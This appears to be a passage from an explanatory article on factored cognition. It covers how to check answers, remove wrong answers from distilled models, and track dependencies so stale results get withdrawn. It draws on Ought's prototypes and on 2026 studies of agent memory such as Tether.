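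A test that checks the answer by a different method is more likely to catch an error. For example, if the stored answer to 5,019 × 300 is 1,550,700, dividing it by 300 gives 5,169 instead of 5,019, which exposes the error without repeating the multiplication. Ought listed tests for the parts of a problem among the strategies that seemed to help participants in its Relay experiments.

### Removing an answer from a trained model

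An operator can remove a wrong answer from a table by deleting one entry, or a few if the same answer is stored under several wordings. Marking the entry as withdrawn is often better than deleting it, because the old text helps to identify the trees that used it. An outdated answer may also be right for a question about the past.

A model distilled from the table has no such entry. Training combines the effect of the wrong answer with that of all the other examples, and the model may have picked up related mistakes on questions that were never in the table. The operator has three options:

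- **Retraining without the wrong examples** removes the cause, but repeats the cost of training. If a wrong answer entered in round 5 of 20 in iterated amplification, the later rounds may need new training answers too.
- **Further training on corrected examples** costs less, but the model may learn the correction only for wordings close to those examples.
- **A small table of corrections, checked before the model,** works immediately and reliably for the questions it contains, but leaves the model's other answers as they are.

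All three are easier if the operator keeps the original table and its dependency records after distillation, because they show which training examples came from the wrong answer.

### What developers have built and tested

Most of these methods have no test in a factored cognition system:

| Method | In factored cognition | In other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying stored actions after a correction | Possible in principle in Patchwork and Affable, but Ought published no test | Standard in build systems, with program steps instead of human actions |
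| Persistent workspaces with stale marks | Proposed by Ought | Self-adjusting computation works similarly |
| Edits to a finished tree | By hand in Mosaic; unsolved in Patchwork | Common in build systems |
| Withdrawing dependent answers | No known test | Tested in the memories of language-model agents |
| Asking again at random | No known test | Used in the cache Surplus |
| Removing an answer from a distilled model | No known test; Ought only planned distillation for its prototypes | Not covered by the tests described here |

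Mosaic let people create and edit question trees, as Ought (2018) reported, but it had no automation that could have redone the affected parts.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of dependency records. In its simulated conversations, an agent checks items such as software libraries before publishing them, and remembers which ones passed. Later it learns that something the items depend on has failed, for example that someone has revoked the digital key used to sign a component. The notice names only the key, so the old record that a library passed still looks valid. An agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this way, and 25% even when it could see its entire memory.

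Their system, Tether, saves each result along with the exact items it depends on. Before the agent reads a result, software follows these links and withdraws the result if anything it relies on has failed. The agent then published only 0.3% of the unsafe items and made 37% fewer checks than it would have by checking everything. Withdrawing all results after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. A question tree might not do as well, because the agent's checking tool was always right, while H can make a new mistake when redoing an answer.

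Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a form of truth maintenance on 300 questions and supplied the correct links in advance. Without the step that passes changes on to dependent records, wrong final answers rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance.

Tether had to find the links itself, and its success depended on finding them. When users described how items were connected in one conversation and the agent checked the items in another, it published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the unsafe items. A question tree should have less trouble with this, because the software can record each link when it shows H a subanswer.
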